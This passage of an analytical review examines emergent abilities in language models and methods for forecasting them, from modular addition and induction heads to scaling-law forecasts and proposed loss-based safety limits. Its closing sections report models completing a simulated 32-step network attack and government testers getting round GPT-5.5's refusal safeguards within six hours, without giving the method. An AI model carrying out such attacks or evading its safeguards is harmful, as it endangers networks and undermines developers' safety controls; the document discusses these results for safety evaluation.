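One of their more promising cases is a transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, although nobody had shown it a board. But another study described this representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the model used it to choose moves. They conclude that the evidence for emergent abilities in language models is provocative but incomplete.

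They don't discuss grokking or induction heads, but their conditions fit the modular addition network very well. Five waves and a rule replace thousands of memorised answers, the sines and cosines are a new alphabet, and the description predicts the network's answers to pairs that were not in its training data. Removing the waves confirms that the network uses them. The objection that training programmed the result applies to the ability to add, since correct sums were the target, but not to the method, since the target did not include angles.

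Induction heads meet the demand in small attention-only models, where a two-step rule accounts for nearly all the in-context learning and removing the heads destroys it. They meet it only in part in large models, because nobody has shown how much of the in-context learning the rule explains there. The Shakespeare model and grokking in linear regression do not meet it. Neither does the split between successful and failed runs, unless someone explains what the successful runs do differently. The strongest case is modular addition, where the new description came with more training or more examples, and Nanda and colleagues found the same algorithm in one-layer and two-layer networks.

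### The case against requiring an explanation

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík defends a broader view in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*. He agrees that a definition of emergence should refer to what happens inside the network rather than to the shape of a score. But he thinks searching for a mechanistic explanation is not a satisfactory goal. In his view, an ability is emergent because it belongs to the whole network, arises from many simple neurons acting together, and can't be deduced from a description of what each neuron does. He counts grokking, a sudden move from memorising to understanding, as an example.

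Havlík is right that a network can have an ability that none of its neurons has. But this test is too weak, because almost any ability of any network passes it, including reciting memorised answers. Unlike the demand for a simpler description, it can't distinguish the network before grokking from the network after it.

Havlík also goes too far when he says that, even in principle, there is no satisfactory way to deduce a network's ability to generalise from the activity of its neurons. Nanda and colleagues made such a deduction for one small network, using its parameters to explain how it adds pairs of numbers it has never seen. Havlík compares neural networks to Bedau's weakly emergent systems, but the behaviour of those systems as a whole can be derived from their parts by simulation.

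Havlík could reply that the explanation succeeded because it did not describe individual neurons. Nanda and colleagues describe waves and angles, much as an engineer describes pressure rather than molecules, and they found the waves only by studying a network that had already learned. This is a reasonable account of what they did, but it brings Havlík close to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who ask for that sort of higher-level description. They still disagree about large language models, for which nobody has a comparable description of the whole. Havlík is willing to call the models' abilities emergent already, while the other three would wait until someone finds such a description.

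## Predicting new capabilities from smaller systems

When people call an ability unpredictable, they often have evidence only that nobody predicted it. To test whether anyone could have, someone has to write down a forecast based on small systems and compare it with what a large one does. Broad asked what an archangel could deduce in theory, but a developer wants to know what a model will do before paying to train it. A correct forecast is more impressive if the forecaster made it before the result was known and for a system much larger than the old ones.

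### Predictable loss and surprising abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that developers can predict a larger model's loss but not which particular things it will be able to do. For example, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8 per cent and the 175-billion-parameter model 80 per cent. Ganguli and colleagues compare predicting abilities to predicting the weather, where the average for a season is easier to predict than a single day. But meteorologists do forecast single days, so the comparison doesn't show that new abilities must come as a surprise.

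They also point out that people can ask a language model almost anything, so it may have abilities that nobody has thought to test. The makers of the game AI Dungeon, for example, trained GPT-3 further for fantasy role-play, and players found ways to make it discuss any subject. Extending a trend can't predict such abilities, because nobody has measured them.

A year later, OpenAI reported some successful forecasts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own computer code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It used the formula

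loss = aCᵇ + c,

where C is the computation used in training, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of computation removes. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and it was very accurate.

OpenAI also forecast scores on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that produce a working program. OpenAI found that, over a group of problems,

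average of −ln(pass rate) = αC⁻ᵏ,

where α and k are positive constants. Suppose a small model solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts, which makes −ln(pass rate) about 4.6, and that this number halves with each tenfold increase in computation. The pass rate then rises from 1 per cent to 10, 32 and 56 per cent.

The company registered these forecasts before training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method works only for problems that every model in the comparison solves at least once in many attempts, because otherwise nobody can estimate the small models' pass rates. So OpenAI had shown that it could extend an existing trend, but not that it could predict an ability that small models lacked.

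The same report describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which OpenAI's earlier models got worse as they grew, but GPT-4 did better. The model has to judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds, and it can go wrong by looking at whether the person won. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a further decline. OpenAI kept GPT-4's size and training methods secret, so outsiders can't tell whether size caused the reversal.

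### Finding a jump before it happens

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on the case that OpenAI had left out, in which every available model is still guessing. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models begin to improve on a task at a higher loss than models that only see a few examples in the prompt, and that more fine-tuning examples move this starting point further. Their method uses the shift to work backwards:

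1. Take versions of a small model from different points in its training, each with its own loss L.
2. Fine-tune each version on different numbers of examples, D, and record the scores.
3. Describe the scores by the formula A × max(E − L, 0) + B. They stay at B until the loss falls below E, and then rise in a straight line.
4. Let the starting point depend on the number of examples through E = k(log D)ᵅ + C, where k, α and C are constants, and fit all the constants together.
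5. Reduce D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the loss at which models should begin to improve without fine-tuning.

They fitted the formula to a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. They then removed the later versions of the small model to see how far ahead they could predict. For MMLU, the method still worked with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to show the ability had used, and for school mathematics problems with 3.9 times less. The figure was only 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical and 1.9 for everyday reasoning.

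An error of 0.1 in loss can mean a large error in predicted model size. Snell and colleagues also applied the method to hard programming problems that all three of Meta's LLaMA 2 models failed almost completely. It put the threshold 0.15 below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model. They estimate that reaching this threshold would take about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, a forecast that was off by 0.1 could count as a success even though the model needed to be two or three times larger than predicted. The error matters less for small models because their loss falls faster as they grow.

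Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning has this effect. It may bring out an ability the small model already had, in which case the large model differs from the small one only in degree. Or it may speed up the formation of a mechanism the small model lacked.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer method, which makes the test easier instead of changing the model. The researchers show the model part of a worked solution, either its opening or a copy with some of the words blanked out, and call the share shown the hint level, H. Models trained with less than 10²² operations scored close to zero on school mathematics problems without hints, but nearly all of them scored above 7 per cent when half the words of the solution were visible.

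The scores followed an S-shaped curve in which more hints had much the same effect as more computation. In its simplest form the curve is

score = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z = β₁ × log C + β₂ × H + β₃.

If showing a model another tenth of the solution helps as much as tripling the computation, then a small model's results with hints indicate how a larger model will do without them. One can fit the curve to the small models' results at every hint level, then use it to predict a large model's result with no hints (H = 0).

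In their best case, van Adrichem and colleagues used another kind of hint, in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each word of the answer. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, they predicted the score of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9 per cent. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across all their tests, their method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

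| Forecast | Ratio of computation, new model to old | Small models' results on the original task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss (OpenAI) | 10,000 | Loss already falling |
| GPT-4 on selected programming problems (OpenAI) | 1,000 | Some successes |
| Start of improvement on MMLU (Snell and colleagues) | 4.3 | At chance |
| Start of improvement in everyday reasoning (Snell and colleagues) | 1.9 | At chance |
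| School mathematics score (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 1,000 | Close to zero |

The last row is a large advance, but the big model already existed when the researchers tried the method. Their main comparison also leaves out families in which every model scores zero, because they consider predicting those trivial, though it is trivial only for someone who already knows the result. The method could also predict jumps that never happen, and the excluded families are where one would look for such errors.

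### Predicting one ability from others

Most developers train only a few sizes of each model, which leaves few points for fitting a curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, pooled 77 public models from 21 families. They didn't compare the models directly by computation, because the same amount produces a better model in some families than in others.

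Ruan and colleagues first collected each model's scores on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical technique, to find a few measures, each a weighted combination of the scores, that account for most of the differences between models. Three measures accounted for about 97 per cent of the variation, and the first, roughly an average of all the tests, for nearly 80 per cent. Within a family of models, this first measure rose in a straight line with the logarithm of computation. Finally, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating the three measures to a model's score on a new task.

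Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. The tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, which Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. Although the weaker models scored only slightly better than chance, the curves fitted to them predicted where scores would start to rise sharply. With so many models to compare, the supposed jumps turned out to be steep but smooth. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The forecasts held up, and they could not have been adjusted to fit the newer models, which did not exist when the formulas were published.

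However, the method needs the new model's scores on the other tests. It predicted how well GPT-4 would carry out many-step tasks as an agent, using weaker models' results and GPT-4's own scores in subjects such as programming. This helps someone who has GPT-4 and wants to avoid an expensive test. A developer who has not yet trained the model must first forecast its scores on the other tests from the amount of training computation, and any error in that forecast carries over into the final one.

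### How often a simple trend holds

These successes come from tasks that researchers chose. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much to interpret or showed no trend. Jumps were only one of these five irregularities, so the remaining 61 per cent of tasks can't all be counted as emergent abilities.

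Scores on the same task sometimes followed different patterns in different studies. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, they went up and down in one set of experiments but followed a clean trend in another, where, among other differences, the questions had more answer options. Another test seemed to show no trend only because the models were too similar in loss. Some of the irregularity therefore comes from the experiments and might disappear with better methods, as Lourie and colleagues themselves suggest.

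*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.2 and each of the others 0.1 gets the question right. If a larger model gives the right option 0.3 but one wrong option 0.35, it gets the question wrong despite giving the right option a higher probability than the smaller model did. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers too.

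Poor tuning of small models is another cause of failed predictions. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied the training settings, such as how far each step changes the parameters. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable trend in loss. With 256 combinations, the trend was accurate. Small models are more sensitive to these settings, so someone who tests only a few combinations may conclude that the models are too small to give good predictions when they are only poorly tuned. Even with good settings, small errors grow as researchers extend the trend to larger models. The study also measured only loss, which is easier to predict than abilities.

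Chance also limits how well new capabilities can be predicted. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports that a researcher could get either a jump or a steady rise by choosing which random starts to plot. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes similar variation in Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten runs at each size. If the same training setup can lead to success or failure, a forecast based on size alone can at best give a probability.

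Looking inside a training run may give better predictions. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), Howe followed 30 small transformers that differed only in their random start. The head that marks each word with the one before it formed earlier than the induction head, which relies on it. Howe used the earlier head to predict when the induction head would appear, typically 975 steps ahead, or about 15 per cent of training. The order in which the runs acquired the ability closely matched the forecasts, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

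The warning sign failed in an artificial language where the first head was useful on its own, giving a false alarm in all ten runs that could not acquire the full ability. Adding a second condition removed the false alarms, but Howe could specify it only because researchers already knew how induction heads work. For most abilities of large models, nobody knows which signs to watch for.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

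The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many test results into a single score. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025, with OpenAI's GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. That is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year that Epoch has measured since late 2024. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index, according to the newsletter writer Zvi in *AI #195*.

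Scores rose much faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.50 per cent when it came out in March 2026, 30 per cent in late July and 62.7 per cent in early September. The last figure comes from the foundation's standard set-up, which gives no developer's model special help.

The steady index and the sudden rise are compatible because the index averages many tests. The rise also looks steadier when scores are converted to odds, the share of points won divided by the share lost. On ARC-AGI-3, the odds went from about 0.005 to 0.43 in four months and then to 1.7 in six weeks, roughly tripling each month in both periods. Three scores from different models are too few to establish a law, and nobody could have calculated this rate in March, when there was no earlier score to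 compare.

Neither series isolates the effect of quantity, since newer models also have new training methods and tools. On the same day in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The model was the same, so the additional 37 points came from the software.

OpenAI's figures on loss are better evidence about training methods. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the loss of the company's models on a fixed set of text, which he called "log-perplexity". It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi notes that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, though it came out nearly three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost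 entirely from post-training (further training after the first stage on ordinary text) and from teaching models to reason in writing before they answer.

If that is right, much of the improvement between 2023 and late 2025 is not evidence about what more of the same can do. Pachocki's figures may not be exactly comparable, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and longer tokens are harder to predict. But this change is unlikely to have hidden a large improvement. Loss has fallen again since GPT-5.3, and OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computation, so even the recent fall reflects both better methods and greater scale.

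### A simulated network attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take an expert 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can also complete it.

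The average number of steps completed and the share of attacks finished measure different things, so going from half the steps to a finished attack does not necessarily mean a system has gained a new ability. An average of 16 out of 32 steps is compatible with any completion rate from zero, if every attempt stops halfway, to 50 per cent, if half the attempts fail before completing a step and the others finish.

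A simple model shows how the two measures can diverge. Suppose a system takes the 32 steps in order, succeeds at each with the same probability p, and stops at its first failure. Its chance of completing all 32 is p³². The same arithmetic applies to exact-match scoring.

| Chance of success at each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
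| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

The first improvement halves the failure rate and doubles the number of steps completed, but the system still almost never finishes. The second improvement, of the same kind, lets it finish about one attempt in five. On this model, a system that averages 16 steps would finish 22 per cent of the time, and one that averages 18 steps would finish 30 per cent of the time. The difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could therefore be small. The sample is also very small, since 3 successes in 10 attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

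In a real network, some steps are much harder than others. If Opus 4.6 always got stuck at step 17 because it lacked one technique, and Mythos Preview had that technique, the later model would have an ability that the earlier one lacked. Records of where each attempt stopped would help show whether this happened, whereas an average can't show it. Even a clear difference would not show that size was the cause, because the two models may also differ in training and in how well they use tools.

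### Thresholds for safety

Developers and governments use tests like AISI's to decide when a model needs stronger precautions. A developer might promise, for example, to restrict access once a model can complete a network attack by itself. But the results come from existing models, while the decision to train or release the next one depends on what it will do.

A threshold based on completed attacks gives little warning. In the table above, a system that succeeds at 80 per cent of steps looks harmless, yet halving its failure rate twice makes it dangerous. An attacker can also try more than once. A system that completes an attack 3 per cent of the time has about a 26 per cent chance of completing at least one in ten attempts, and one that does so 30 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance. A cautious developer would therefore set the threshold at an earlier sign, such as how many steps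 the system completes or whether it succeeds with hints.

If the next model will use ten times the computation, a method that can forecast only a fourfold increase can't predict how it will perform. But Snell and colleagues found that versions saved during training were as useful for forecasting as separately trained small models. A developer could therefore pause a quarter of the way through training, test the unfinished model and forecast how the finished one will perform, at least on tasks where the method works that far ahead.

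All these methods require somebody to name the ability first. To avoid this, Pachocki proposes limits on loss itself, combined with other measurements. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. He admits that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects new abilities between a loss of 0.70 and 0.68, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

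A limit on loss would work as a tripwire only for unknown abilities that come from the first stage of training. It would hardly have registered a change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In a list of weaknesses reproduced in Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki concedes that reasoning in writing greatly improves a model without reducing its loss. He adds that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and that smaller reductions will mean larger gains in ability as models approach it. Fixed intervals of loss would then become less safe over time.

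Companies also use different text and tokens, so the same perplexity score can mean different things. Microsoft's AI chief made this objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, which notes that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

Even a well-placed threshold protects people only if the precautions work. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards meant to make it refuse dangerous requests. AISI's experts found a way around them in six hours, and it worked for every kind of request they tried. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version.
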